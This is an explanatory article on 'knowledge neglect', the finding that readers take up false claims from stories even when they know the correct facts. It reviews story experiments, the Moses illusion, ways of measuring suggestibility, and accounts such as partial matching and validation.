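# Knowledge neglect: why readers absorb false claims they know enough to reject

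## What knowledge neglect is and how it is measured

A person who knows that Moscow is the capital of Russia can read a story in which a character calls St. Petersburg the capital, miss the error, and soon afterwards write "St. Petersburg" on a general knowledge test. Psychologists call this failure to use correct, relevant knowledge that is in memory "knowledge neglect". *Knowledge neglect* (Fazio, 2020), the abstract of a talk, explains the term with the same two cities. The experiments go back to 2003 and are older than the name. Duke University lists a lecture called "Knowledge neglect" that the memory researcher Elizabeth Marsh gave in May 2009, and Marsh and Sharda Umanath used the title again for a book chapter in 2014.

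The St. Petersburg case has two stages, and a reader can fail at either. A story error is a false statement that the experimenters put in the story. Detection is noticing, while reading, that the statement is false. Adoption is later giving it as one's own answer or endorsing it as true. A reader may miss the error and still write "Moscow" on the test because "St. Petersburg" does not come to mind. She may also notice the error and still write "St. Petersburg".

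Ignorance can produce the same wrong answer. Someone who never learned the capital of Russia and picks up St. Petersburg from a story has learned a falsehood, but she had no correct answer to neglect. The same is true of a reader who completely forgot the capital before she opened the story. Knowledge neglect requires that the reader still have the fact in memory, and the usual evidence is that she can give it when asked on another occasion. A temporary failure to recall the fact still counts as knowledge neglect. In *Fact or Fake?*, a short essay for general readers, Fazio describes readers who have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it to spot the error.

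Knowledge neglect also differs from persuasion, in which a writer gives reasons and the reader changes her mind because of them. A story error comes without reasons, usually in a subordinate clause of a sentence about something more important to the plot. Some research on fiction falls between the two. Prentice and colleagues reported in 1997 that readers of stories came to accept that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs, and that mental illness is contagious. Beliefs like these can't be tested with a one-word answer, so experimenters ask readers how much they agree, and it can be hard to tell what a given reader believed beforehand or how firmly. Most work on knowledge neglect uses facts with one right answer, such as the capital of Russia, because an experimenter can find out whether a reader knew them.

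### Two kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish general knowledge, or semantic memory, from memory for particular occasions, or episodic memory. The fact that Moscow is the capital of Russia is general knowledge, and most people who know it cannot say when or where they learned it. Remembering that you read about St. Petersburg in a story this afternoon is episodic memory, and the record left by that reading is called an episodic trace.

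When asked for Russia's capital, the reader of the story can answer from general knowledge (Moscow) or from a fresh episodic memory of the story (St. Petersburg). Researchers try to tell the two apart by asking people how an answer came to them. Barber, Rajaram and Marsh (2008), in *Fact learning*, had participants read stories with correct and misleading information and then label their test answers "Remember", "Just Know" or "Familiar", once soon after reading and again after a delay. In studies of this type, "Remember" means that the person recalls the occasion of learning the answer, and "Just Know" means that the answer comes to mind without that recollection, as most general knowledge does.

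Remembering where information came from matters because the source marks it as fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical article, describes the ability to keep remembered fact apart from remembered fiction as critical for adaptive behaviour, since people plan and decide better when they rely on what is true of the real world. A reader who remembers the name St. Petersburg but forgets that it came from a story loses that reason to disregard it, though people's beliefs about where they learned an error are complicated.

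### The story experiment

Most later studies follow the procedure that Marsh, Meade and Roediger set up in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003). Houts adapts it in a master's thesis, *Facts from Fiction* (2021), describing the method in detail and crediting them with arguably launching this line of research.

Experimenters begin with facts that have a short, definite answer, such as the name of the largest ocean, and write short stories that mention them in passing. Each of the original stories had six such references. In 2004 Marsh published a set of the materials, nine stories of five to seven pages each. The stories are this long because participants who find too many errors in too little text work out what the experiment is about and start hunting for mistakes. But attention wanes over many pages, and not every study checks that participants took in what they read. If a participant skims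 past an error, her answers make the effect of reading it look smaller than it is.

Each reference to a fact in the story has three versions. In the correct version, the narrator sails across "the Pacific Ocean, the largest ocean in the world". The misleading version replaces "Pacific" with "Atlantic". In the neutral version, the narrator sails across the largest ocean in the world without naming it. The rest of the story stays the same, so any difference in later answers has to come from the name. Experimenters can also rotate the versions so that each fact is correct for some readers, misleading for others and neutral for the rest. Otherwise, one condition might happen to have easier facts than another.

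After the stories, participants do a short filler task. The original study used a visual-spatial task, which occupies people without giving them facts or words relevant to the questions. The task is meant to clear the last sentences of the story from mind, so that participants have to answer the test from memory.

Participants take the general knowledge test last. For one question, they write the name of the largest ocean in the world instead of choosing it from a list. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answer can pick the Atlantic by guessing, and seeing the word "Pacific" may help someone remember an answer they couldn't otherwise recall. Answers to an open question are either correct, the error from the story, or something else, including a blank.

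Later studies adapted this design. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, used the same three kinds of reference to test whether readers also draw conclusions from a story and add them to their general knowledge. Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022), in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, again used stories with accurate and misleading information, followed by a free-response test, but varied who told the story.

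### What the first experiments found

In three experiments, Marsh and colleagues found that participants used the stories to answer the questions, whether the stories had the facts right or wrong. Reading a correct reference made a correct answer more likely. Reading a misleading one made participants more likely to give the error and, as Houts describes the results, less likely to answer correctly. Reading affected answers about both obscure and better-known facts. The better-known facts are more relevant to knowledge neglect, because most people who read an error about an obscure fact don't know enough to reject it.

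Reading the stories more than once increased their effect, for errors as well as for correct facts. When participants came back after a week, the stories' effects were strongest for items that had also appeared on the first session's test. Giving an answer once apparently helps to preserve it, which is a problem for experimenters who want to test people's knowledge in advance. Participants knew they were drawing on the stories, yet reading them also increased their belief that they had known the answers before the experiment.

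Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, call the basic pattern robust and note that it occurs even when the errors contradict well-known facts. Houts split and shortened the original stories, so that each new one had three references instead of six. Readers were still less accurate after reading false information, and they produced the error more often when it was plausible.

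### Baseline and suggestibility

Some people will answer "St. Petersburg" without having read any story. The city was the capital of the Russian Empire for most of two centuries, and a good story error is usually a mistake that people already make from time to time. The baseline is how often people give the wrong answer without having read it, and the neutral version of the story supplies it. Suggestibility is the increase over that baseline. If $p_M$ is the share of questions answered with the story error after the misleading version, and $p_N$ the share after the neutral version, then

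$$\text{suggestibility} = p_M - p_N$$

The numbers below are invented, and round, to show how the calculation goes. Suppose that each version of the stories leads to 100 answers.

| Version read | Correct answer | Story error | Other answer or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 2 | 13 |
| Neutral | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Misleading | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Suggestibility here is 30 minus 5, or 25 percentage points. Reporting the 30 alone would overstate the story's effect, because it includes 5 points of errors that people would have made anyway.

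The table also shows a second sign of harm, a fall in correct answers from 70 after the neutral version to 50 after the misleading one. Houts counts both this fall and the rise in errors as measures of what she calls the misinformation effect, and the two need not be equal. In this example, 25 more answers repeat the story's error, of which 20 (on balance) replace correct answers and 5 replace wrong guesses and blanks. Those 5 seem to come from people who did not know the answer and learned something false. The 20 are harder to attribute to ignorance, since about that many more answers would have been right without the error. When a study has no separate test of what its readers knew, the fall in correct answers is therefore better evidence of knowledge neglect than the rise in errors, although it cannot show which readers were affected.

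A separate test of that kind, called a knowledge check, lets researchers calculate suggestibility for known facts only. Suppose it shows that readers knew 80 of the 100 answers in each condition, and that they gave the story error for 4 of those 80 after the neutral version and 20 after the misleading one. The error rates are 5% and 25%, so suggestibility for known facts is 20 points. Among the 20 unknown facts, 1 error after the neutral version and 10 after the misleading one would give rates of 5% and 50%, and a suggestibility of 45 points. The overall figure of 25 points combines these two results, and a different combination could have produced the same figure. Only the figure for known facts measures knowledge neglect, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the knowledge check.

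### How experimenters establish that readers knew

The easiest check on what participants already know uses published norms, which are tables of how often people answer a given question correctly. Nelson and Narens published the standard set, covering 300 general-information questions, in 1980. According to Houts, a later group of researchers used these norms to sort facts into easy ones (Venice is the Italian city known for its canals) and hard ones (General Meade led the Union army at Gettysburg). Using norms takes none of the participants' time and gives them no hint of what comes later in the experiment.

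The weakness of norms is that they measure how well known a fact is in a different group of people. If 90% of the norming sample knew an answer, one reader in ten may still not know it, and a suggestibility of 8 points could in principle come entirely from that tenth. Knowledge also varies between samples and over time, so a question that most students could answer in 1980 may be obscure now, or the reverse. The neutral condition partly addresses this by measuring how many of the experiment's own participants can answer without help. But the result is still an average, so it can't show whether a particular reader who wrote "St. Petersburg" knew the answer was Moscow.

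Researchers establish whether each person knew the correct fact by testing them afterwards. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) gave participants statements that contradicted stored knowledge, then checked that knowledge after the experiment. Fazio describes the same check in research on the Moses illusion, in which people answer how many animals Moses took on the Ark without noticing that the name is wrong. The researchers counted only students who could later say that it was Noah. Testing knowledge last avoids alerting participants to the errors or reminding them of the correct answers before they read.

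A final knowledge check can, however, mistake readers misled by the story for readers who never knew the answer. Suppose ten readers all knew that Moscow was the capital, and three adopt St. Petersburg from the story. If two of those three still answer "St. Petersburg" at the final check, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that they never knew the capital and exclude them. That leaves one adopter among eight readers, or 12.5%, when the true rate was 30%. The risk is greatest when the check repeats a question that readers have just answered wrongly. The result also depends on the format of the check and how strictly the experimenter defines knowledge, because a person may recognise "Moscow" in a list of four cities without being able to recall it from memory.

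Testing participants beforehand avoids this contamination because they have not yet seen the error. In *Creating illusions of knowledge: Learning errors that contradict prior knowledge* (2013), participants answered the questions on an initial test and rated their confidence before they read anything false. The ratings help identify lucky guesses, since a correct answer given with the highest confidence is much better evidence of knowledge than one given as a guess.

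A reader who is tested early, though, may learn which facts the experimenters care about and read the stories more suspiciously than she would read a novel. She also has to retrieve "Moscow", and the one-week results of Marsh and colleagues suggest that retrieving an answer once helps people remember it. Both effects should help her resist the error. If readers still adopt errors about facts they had answered correctly and confidently, the design probably understates how often this happens to people who haven't been tested.

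## How much protection prior knowledge gives

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Lisa Fazio, Elizabeth Marsh and three colleagues tested participants' general knowledge two weeks before giving them stories to read. The gap made participants less likely to look for particular facts as they read. The stories contained errors, such as a statement that Franklin invented the light bulb. Participants then took another general knowledge test, which showed whether someone who had first written "Edison" now wrote "Franklin".

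Participants gave errors from the stories as answers to questions they had previously got right, even those they had answered with the highest level of confidence. Fazio and colleagues also report that the effect of reading an error was "equivalent" whether or not participants had known the fact. They conclude that prior knowledge offered no protection.

That is a much stronger claim than that a story sometimes misleads people who know better. If knowledge gave even partial protection, errors about known facts should mislead readers less than errors about unknown ones. For example, a suggestibility of 20 points for known facts and 45 for unknown ones would mean that knowledge prevented more than half of the harm. The experiment found no gap of that kind.

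### Whether a correct answer proves knowledge

A correct answer on one occasion is good but not conclusive evidence of knowledge. The person may have guessed, or may have known the answer at the first session but failed to recall it at the second, when "Franklin" came to mind from the story. The confidence ratings help with both problems, because someone who is certain of an answer is unlikely to have guessed it or to forget it within a fortnight. The high-confidence answers are therefore the experiment's best evidence that a story can mislead people about things they know. Fazio and colleagues report that the effect occurred for these answers, but not that it was as large as for the rest.

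Researchers usually control for forgetting with a neutral version of the story, whose readers have had the same two weeks to forget. In an invented example, participants answer 100 questions correctly at the first session. After the neutral version, they answer 85 of these correctly, give the story's error for 3, and answer the other 12 wrong in some other way or leave them blank. After the misleading version, they answer 85 correctly and give the story's error for 15. Suggestibility, the difference in story errors, is 12 points. But the number of correct answers is the same, so on balance the extra story errors have only replaced other errors and blanks on questions whose answers readers had forgotten.

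If readers give 85 correct answers after two weeks in the neutral condition, but the misleading version leads to 68 correct answers, 23 errors and 9 other responses, forgetting alone can't explain the 17 fewer correct answers. Subtracting the baseline from the error rate therefore doesn't fully control for forgetting, and researchers also have to compare the correct answers.

Mistakes in sorting the facts blur the comparison between known and unknown ones as well. Some "known" facts are lucky guesses, and some "unknown" facts are ones that the participant could have recalled on a better day. Let $a$ be the share of supposedly known facts that the participant did not know, and $b$ the share of supposedly unknown facts that she did. If reading an error adds $s_K$ points to the error rate for facts she really knows and $s_U$ points for facts she really doesn't, the experimenter will on average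 observe a gap of

$$(1 - a - b)(s_U - s_K)$$

This assumes that wrongly sorted facts behave like other facts of their true kind. With $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 20%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. Sorting errors can therefore hide some of the protection that knowledge gives, but they could hide all of it only if the first test barely measured what people know.

### What "no protection" means

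Two effects can be equal in percentage points and very unequal as ratios. People who know that Edison invented the light bulb will rarely write "Franklin" unprompted, so the baseline for known facts is usually the lower of the two. These invented figures show what follows:

| Fact before reading | Story error after neutral version | Story error after misleading version | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
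| Known | 2% | 22% | 20 | 11 to 1 |
| Unknown | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3 to 1 |

Measured in points, knowledge makes no difference here. Measured as a ratio, errors about known facts appear to increase far more, mostly because their 2% baseline is so low. If both rates tripled instead, errors about known facts would rise from 2% to 6% and errors about unknown facts from 10% to 30%. Measured in points, knowledge would then appear to have prevented most of the harm. The effect can be equal on both scales only if the baselines match.

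Points are usually the more useful scale because they count the extra wrong answers that reading causes. Suggestibility is also measured in points, so the 2013 result probably means that the rise in points was about the same.

In the table, readers still made fewer errors about facts they knew (22%) than about facts they didn't (30%). This is compatible with the claim that knowledge doesn't protect readers from a false text, because knowledge may lower the number of errors a person makes overall without reducing the number that reading a false statement adds.

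Even when errors rise equally for known and unknown facts, correct answers can fall much more for the known facts, because readers started with more correct answers there.

"Equivalent" may be too strong a word, because finding no reliable difference between two effects does not rule out a modest one. The fewer people who took part, and the fewer facts each of them read about, the larger the difference that could have been missed.

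This protection is hard to measure because experimenters can randomly assign which version of a story someone reads, but not which facts she knows. The facts that people know tend to be famous, and the wrong answers that go with them are often famous too. A famous wrong answer such as Franklin is easier to remember than an inventor the reader has never heard of. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) point out in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* that existing knowledge supports new learning. Knowledge could therefore help a reader reject some errors while making others easier to remember. If the two effects were about the same size, knowledge would give no protection on balance, even though it protected some readers from some errors.

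A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the participant has lost the right one. The same review describes true and false versions as competing in memory, so a participant who writes "Franklin" today may write "Edison" next month. Fazio and colleagues write of errors entering the knowledge base, but their final test shows only that participants took something from the stories, not that the error replaced what they already knew.

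Related research uses the phrase with other meanings. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* concerns how true people judge a repeated statement to be, rather than whether they give an error as their own answer. The 2013 experiment compares facts that a person knows with facts that she doesn't, so it doesn't show whether specialists read their own subject more critically. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) addresses that question.

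### When an error slips past

Prior knowledge can first help when readers encounter an error, since they can't catch a wrong name without knowing the right one. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, studied what happens when people miss the error. They used distorted questions, like the one about Moses and the Ark, instead of stories. They varied how common the distortions were, recorded which ones participants caught, and later gave a general knowledge test.

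Participants overlooked many of the distortions, and missing one made them more likely to give the error as an answer later. Prior knowledge did not prevent this either. For example, someone who had overlooked the substitution of Moses for Noah might answer "Moses" when later asked who took the animals on the Ark.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) cite word-by-word reading times from an earlier experiment in which people spent, if anything, longer on the distorted term when they missed the distortion than when they caught it, so those who missed it were not skipping over the name. Reading a name can leave a trace in episodic memory whether or not the reader objects to it.

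It is less certain how far missing an error causes the later mistake, because people don't miss errors at random. Someone with a shaky memory of the Bible is more likely to miss that Moses has been substituted for Noah, and also more likely to name Moses later, even if missing the error has no effect of its own. A knowledge check removes people who can't name Noah at all, but those who remain may still differ in how sure they are of the answer.

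The later mistakes also make the illusion harder to measure. If someone fails to notice the wrong name in the Moses question and therefore answers "Moses" on the final knowledge check, the analysis excludes her, just as it can exclude misled readers in the story experiment. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that typical analyses probably underestimate the Moses illusion.

The results of Bottoms and colleagues don't quite fit the idea that knowledge gives no protection. Participants caught some distortions, which they could only do by using what they knew, and they were more likely to repeat the ones they missed as answers later. Some of the people who caught an error presumably avoided repeating it for that reason. Perhaps readers of stories catch so few errors that the benefit is too small to show up, or perhaps famous wrong names are memorable enough to offset it. The results most clearly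 support a narrower claim, that knowing better does not stop people from repeating an error they missed.

Participants caught more of the distortions when distortions were more common. They might have compared the questions with their knowledge more carefully, or they might just have become more willing to object. Their responses to correct questions can show which happened. If the share of distorted questions they reject rises from 40% to 60% while the share of correct questions they wrongly reject stays at 5%, they have become better at telling the two apart. If wrongful rejections also rise, from 5% to 25%, they have only become more willing to object.

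Experiments with many errors in their texts are likely to overestimate how well people catch errors in ordinary reading. Novels and newspapers normally contain far fewer errors, and their readers have less reason to expect one.

### Whether fresher knowledge helps

If readers miss false claims because the right answer does not come to mind in time, making it easier to recall just before reading should help. Mullet, Umanath and Marsh (2014), in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, tried two ways of doing this. In one experiment, participants studied general knowledge questions with their answers, either a few minutes or a week before reading stories that contained misleading references. In two others, they had to retrieve the answers from memory at the same intervals before reading.

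Studying the answers directly before the stories protected participants from repeating the errors on the later test, but recalling the same answers did not. This is surprising because people usually remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it.

The result also weakens the argument that the experiment with the two-week gap understates the danger because an early test makes people retrieve what they know. That argument now depends on the possibility that an early test makes people suspicious.

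One explanation for why reading an answer works when recalling it doesn't is that study supplies the correct answer to every question, including those a participant could not have answered, whereas retrieval can only bring back what the participant already knows. Some of the protection may therefore come from learning new facts, and only a comparison limited to facts that participants already knew could rule this out. Study also leaves a fresh memory of seeing "Pacific" printed next to the question as the correct answer. When the question appears again on the test, this memory can compete with the memory of the story. A participant who recalled "Pacific" unaided may remember writing it down, but nobody confirmed that she was right.

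Mullet and colleagues suggest another explanation, that retrieving a fact may help people learn a related error afterwards. Work on word lists and similar materials shows that something like this can happen. In *Retrieval speeds context fluctuation*, participants learned several lists and retrieved general knowledge in between. Retrieval improved their memory for later lists and impaired their memory for earlier ones. The proposed reason is that retrieval changes a person's internal context, the mental background stored with whatever they are learning, and that people remember best what they learned in a context similar to the one they are tested in. If this applies to stories, a reader who retrieves "Pacific" and then reads "Atlantic" would store "Atlantic" with a newer context, closer to that of the test.

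But a delay of 15 minutes before the final test removed both effects. Stories of several pages take a while to read, so an error in an early story may come more than 15 minutes before the question about it. A change of context is therefore at best part of the explanation.

Attention may account for more. Someone who has just had to name the largest ocean is likely to notice the words "largest ocean" in a story, and so to take in the name given with them. Similarly, in eyewitness studies, people who recall an event right after seeing it are more likely to repeat misleading details they encounter later. The original details can remain as easy to recall as before, which suggests that early recall helps people learn the new details without weakening their memory of the old ones.

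None of this shows that retrieval leaves readers worse off. Practice in recalling "Pacific" might strengthen the right answer but also make "Atlantic" easier to remember. If so, the two effects would cancel out, leaving readers with no protection. Studying did protect people who had just read the correct version of the fact the story misstated, but outside a laboratory, few readers know in advance which facts a text will get wrong.

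Psychologists have tested how writing down what one knows about a topic, a looser form of retrieval, affects reading itself. Participants read an account of a well-known historical event one sentence at a time, with either the true outcome or a false one at the end. Some accounts, like those in *Fool Me Twice*, use suspense to make the real outcome seem uncertain. One describes how worn out George Washington was after the war, and the false version ends by claiming that he was not elected the first president.

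In one experiment with such stories, 60 students took about half a second longer to read false outcomes than true ones. The delay was 693 milliseconds after a straightforward account and 410 after a suspenseful one, so suspense had weakened the influence of what the students knew. Another 60 students wrote down two facts about the topic before reading each story. Almost a third of these facts were directly relevant to the outcome, but suspense still reduced the delay, from 755 milliseconds to 555.

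The delays show that knowledge affected the students as they read, and the suspense no longer made any difference by the next sentence. But half of the outcomes were false, which may have made the students warier than people normally are when reading history. Readers can also slow down at a false sentence without identifying the error and rejecting it, and the experiments did not test how the students would have answered questions later.

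## Why readers miss errors they could catch

To find out why people miss errors, psychologists have mostly used trick questions instead of stories, since the answer to a question shows at once whether someone caught the mistake. Erickson and Mattson published the first such experiments in 1981. They used the question about Moses and the Ark, and others such as what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story. (The fish swallowed Jonah.)

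In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) modelled their instructions on those used in the 1981 study. They warned participants that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and gave the example of why President Gerald Ford was forced to resign. Ford never resigned, so the correct response was "can't say". Participants who read this and still answered "two" to the Moses question had either missed the error or decided to let it pass.

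*Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's 2002 doctoral thesis, tabulates two decades of this research. It gives a miss rate of 52.3% for the first experiment, which included a check on what participants knew. That experiment used only four questions, so one very deceptive question could have raised the average a lot. Reder and Kusbit found rates between 24% and 35% in five experiments in 1991. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements to judge true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Even at the lowest of these rates, people who were looking for wrong names missed about a quarter of them.

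### Explanations that fit the evidence badly

People who answer "two" are unlikely to be skipping over the name. Erickson and Mattson had participants read each question aloud, and the illusion still occurred. This result isn't decisive, because someone can pronounce a name without thinking about who it refers to. But Reder and Kusbit also found evidence against skipping, since word-by-word reading times were no shorter when people missed the error.

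Brain recordings complicate this a little. According to a 2012 press release from the ESRC, a British research funder, Professor Leuthold's team at the University of Glasgow recorded volunteers' electrical brain activity while they read or listened to sentences containing words that suited the topic but made no sense. When a volunteer missed such a word, the recordings reportedly showed no sign that the brain had registered anything odd. A press release is thin evidence, and the two findings may be compatible, because a reader can spend time on "Moses" and take in that he is a biblical figure without registering that he is the wrong one.

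Reder and Kusbit tested whether people read "Moses" properly but fail to recall Noah. They had some participants study the relevant facts, with the correct names, before seeing the questions. These participants were faster and more accurate overall, but in Büttner's table their miss rate across two experiments is still 31%, compared with 35% without study. In a third experiment, the rates are 24% and 29%. Reder and Kusbit concluded that access to the facts was not the problem. Study may have helped slightly, since the differences all go the same way, but it left most of the illusion in place.

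If the same holds for stories, studying the answers beforehand protected readers mainly at the test, and not by helping them notice errors.

Another possible explanation, politeness, doesn't fit the evidence well. In conversation, people often notice a slip and answer the question the speaker must have meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore any wrong names and answer the gist of each question, and told others to take each question literally and report the wrong names. If people notice the errors anyway, ignoring them is an extra step, so the gist task should have been harder, but it was easier. In one experiment, participants answered about 76% of the gist questions correctly, compared with 62% in the literal task when the question contained few terms related to the answer and 42% when it contained many. Politeness also can't easily explain why people judge a false statement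 about Moses to be true, since that task doesn't involve helping a confused speaker.

Having to answer a question might interfere with checking it, if the answer arrives before the check has finished. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), half of the participants did not have to answer and only pressed a button to say whether each question was distorted. They caught 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer, but they wrongly rejected 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5%.

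Kamas and colleagues measured people's skill at spotting errors separately from their readiness to suspect them. Their sensitivity score, A′, is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who tells distorted and sound questions apart perfectly. It was 0.83 for participants who only looked for errors and 0.79 for those who also answered the questions, a difference small enough to be chance. A second score, for bias, showed that those who only looked for errors were clearly readier to call any question distorted. With 52 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in skill. But it does rule out the need to answer as the main cause of missed errors, because participants who didn't have to answer still accepted 38% of the distorted questions as normal, even though they took longer over each question.

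Carelessness explains at most part of the illusion. Büttner describes a Dutch experiment in which van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans stressed accuracy to some participants, and both accuracy and speed to others. Misses fell from 32.9% to 18.3% when only accuracy was stressed. But those participants also wrongly flagged more questions that had no errors, so part of this improvement, too, came from greater suspicion.

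### Why Moses passes and Nixon does not

Reder and Kusbit were left with the explanation that people compare a question with memory and accept a close match. Kamas and colleagues call this partial matching. They argue that memory has to work this way because people rarely meet a fact in exactly the form they stored it. They cite Luria's patient S., who remembered almost everything exactly as he first met it and had trouble recognising faces because expressions kept changing.

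Readers miss a wrong name only if it bears some resemblance to the right one. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded men in the Bible with stories about water, so people can overlook the error when a question says Moses took the animals on the Ark. People notice when experimenters use Richard Nixon's name instead, because he has nothing to do with the Ark.

Kamas and colleagues explain the difference with a network of linked concepts. Reading a question activates the concepts in it, and activation spreads along their links to related memories, such as the story of the Ark. If that story receives enough activation, the reader takes the question to be about it and answers from it. Total activation is limited, so a word with no links to the story reduces the amount that reaches it.

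They describe this in words, but a simplified version in symbols makes it easier to follow. If concept $i$ in the question gets a share $w_i$ of the total activation, and passes a fraction $c_i$ of that share on to the stored story, the story receives

$$A = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and the reader accepts the match when $A$ reaches a threshold. Suppose that the question contains six concepts with equal shares, that the five besides the name each pass on 90%, and that the threshold is 0.80. The other numbers in the table are invented too.

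| Name in the question | Share of activation | Fraction passed on | Story receives | Match accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 1/6 | 90% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Moses | 1/6 | 60% | 0.85 | Yes |
| MOSES, in capitals | 1/4 | 60% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Moses, after a question about the Red Sea | 1/6 | 20% | 0.78 | No |
| Nixon | 1/6 | 0% | 0.75 | No |

The five sound concepts alone bring the story to 0.75, so the name needs to add only a little for the story to cross the threshold. Moses adds enough, while Nixon adds nothing.

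The third and fourth rows correspond to experiments. Kamas and colleagues printed the key name in capitals, expecting that nobody would then miss the error. Over two experiments, the miss rate fell only from 34% to 25%, and participants also became more likely to reject questions that had a name in capitals but no error. In the model, capitals give "Moses" a larger share of activation, but they strengthen what he shares with Noah as much as what distinguishes him.

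In their last experiment, they instead asked another question just before the critical one. Some participants were first asked which sea Moses parted, which brings to mind something true of Moses and not of Noah. Others were asked which religions study the story of Moses, which has the same answer for Noah. The miss rate was 30% after the first kind of question and 41% after the second, which was about the same as after an unrelated question. Sensitivity, the ability to tell distorted questions from sound ones, rose from about 0.79 to 0.84 with no reliable change in bias. Nothing else they tried improved sensitivity without also making people more suspicious.

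Raising the threshold can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct statements. Someone who half remembers the Bible might reach only 0.84 on the correct question about Noah. If she raises her threshold to 0.86, she will catch the error in the Moses question, but she will also object to the correct one.

Other experiments in Büttner's review support the idea that associations affect which errors readers miss. Dutch readers missed 29% of closely related wrong names and 16% of distantly related ones. In another study, participants first memorised pairs linking the wrong name to words from the sentence's context. Misses then rose from 30% to 44% for close names and from 17% to 32% for distant ones. Half an hour of memorising pairs does not make the two people more similar, so a stronger association alone seems to be enough to make readers miss more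 errors.

People are more likely to miss a wrong name that is close in meaning to the right one if it also sounds similar. In a question about Andrew Johnson's impeachment trial, Shafto and MacKay replaced his name with either Theodore Roosevelt or Lyndon Johnson. All three men became president after an assassination, but only Lyndon Johnson shares Andrew Johnson's surname. Across questions of this type, people caught 91% of unrelated names, 70% of substitutes that were close only in meaning, and 51% of those that were close in both meaning and sound.

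Readers can also miss an error because it fits the scene, even when it doesn't replace one particular correct word. Barton and Sanford asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an air crash. In one version of the question, changing the crash to a bicycle accident raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 26% to 80%. Death and burial fit an air disaster so well that readers hardly examine the word "survivors". Only 23% objected when the question was about where to bury "the surviving dead", a contradiction in terms.

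These results help explain why readers miss some errors in stories. St. Petersburg is a major Russian city and a former capital, so a sentence that calls it the capital of Russia is nearly right. Readers would be much more likely to notice the error if the sentence named Lisbon instead.

### When reading feels easy

Familiar text is usually easy to read, and people tend to take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that they have met something before. Song and Schwarz reasoned that fluent reading would also lead people to trust the first answer that came to mind, so they printed the Moses question either in plain black Arial or in a grey script typeface that was harder to read. Of the 17 students who read the plain version, 15 answered "two" (88%), compared with 8 of the 15 who read the script (53%). In a second experiment, with 60 students and the question about Joshua,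 the proportions were 47% and 23%.

Each student also answered a normal question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% of those who read plain print named Switzerland, compared with 53% of those who read the script. The second experiment showed a smaller drop, from 63% to 50%, which could have been chance. Nobody called this question distorted, but the hard-to-read print seems to have made people less likely to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong.

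The results of the two experiments fit partial matching quite well, although each experiment used only one distorted question, and the first had so few participants that a handful of different answers would have changed the result. Song and Schwarz adopt an account in which readers first check a sentence quickly for possible mismatches, then inspect any they notice more slowly. On this view, anything that makes a sentence feel familiar, such as a wrong name that suits the context or an easy-to-read font, reduces the chance of a second check.

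### Whether readers believe first and check later

Moses questions are odd sentences, and Büttner found that people's ratings of them differed in several important ways from their ratings of sentences from real written texts. People also have to answer them, which isn't true of the sentences in a novel. Research on ordinary reading therefore has to establish whether people compare what they read with what they know when nobody has asked them to, since trick questions can't settle this.

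Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues thought that to understand a statement is to accept it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it takes a second step that a busy reader may never get to. In experiments they published in 1990, participants learned definitions of unfamiliar words, supposedly from the Hopi language. After each definition, a label told them whether it was true or false, and on some trials a tone interrupted them just after the label appeared. The interruptions made participants more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. If readers first understood a statement neutrally and then marked it as true or false, the interruptions should have caused both kinds of error.

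In 1993 the same group had people read crime reports in which the colour of the print showed which statements were false. Some readers had to search for digits at the same time. These distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime look worse, even though they knew what the colour meant.

A simpler explanation could account for both results. A participant who remembers a definition but has forgotten whether it was labeled true or false has to guess, and people generally guess that a statement is true. This would produce the same lopsided errors even if nobody had ever believed the false definitions. The materials also leave out prior knowledge, which matters most for knowledge neglect. No participant knew any Hopi or had heard of the crimes, so none could check the statements against memory.

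Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann took up this last objection in 2009, using claims about both familiar and obscure subjects. When readers had firm knowledge of the subject, interruptions did not make them remember false claims as true. Further experiments tested whether people check claims without meaning to. Participants read a sentence word by word and said whether a particular word was spelled correctly. The truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task, yet they were slower to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word if it made the sentence false. Apparently, they had already judged the sentence false, and this interfered with saying "yes" to the spelling.

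Researchers call this kind of checking validation. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* (Schüler, Blinova and Frick, 2026) describes it as a routine part of comprehension and cites evidence that readers cannot ignore whether a statement is valid, even when ignoring it would help them with their task. The extra half second that students spent on sentences saying George Washington did not become president fits this description.

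Richter and his colleagues have the stronger argument for facts that people know. Gilbert's account remains plausible for claims about which a reader knows nothing, because her only protection is remembering that a claim was labeled false. But automatic checking makes knowledge neglect more puzzling. If readers routinely test sentences against what they know, anyone who knows that Moscow is the capital of Russia should notice the error when a story says it is St. Petersburg.

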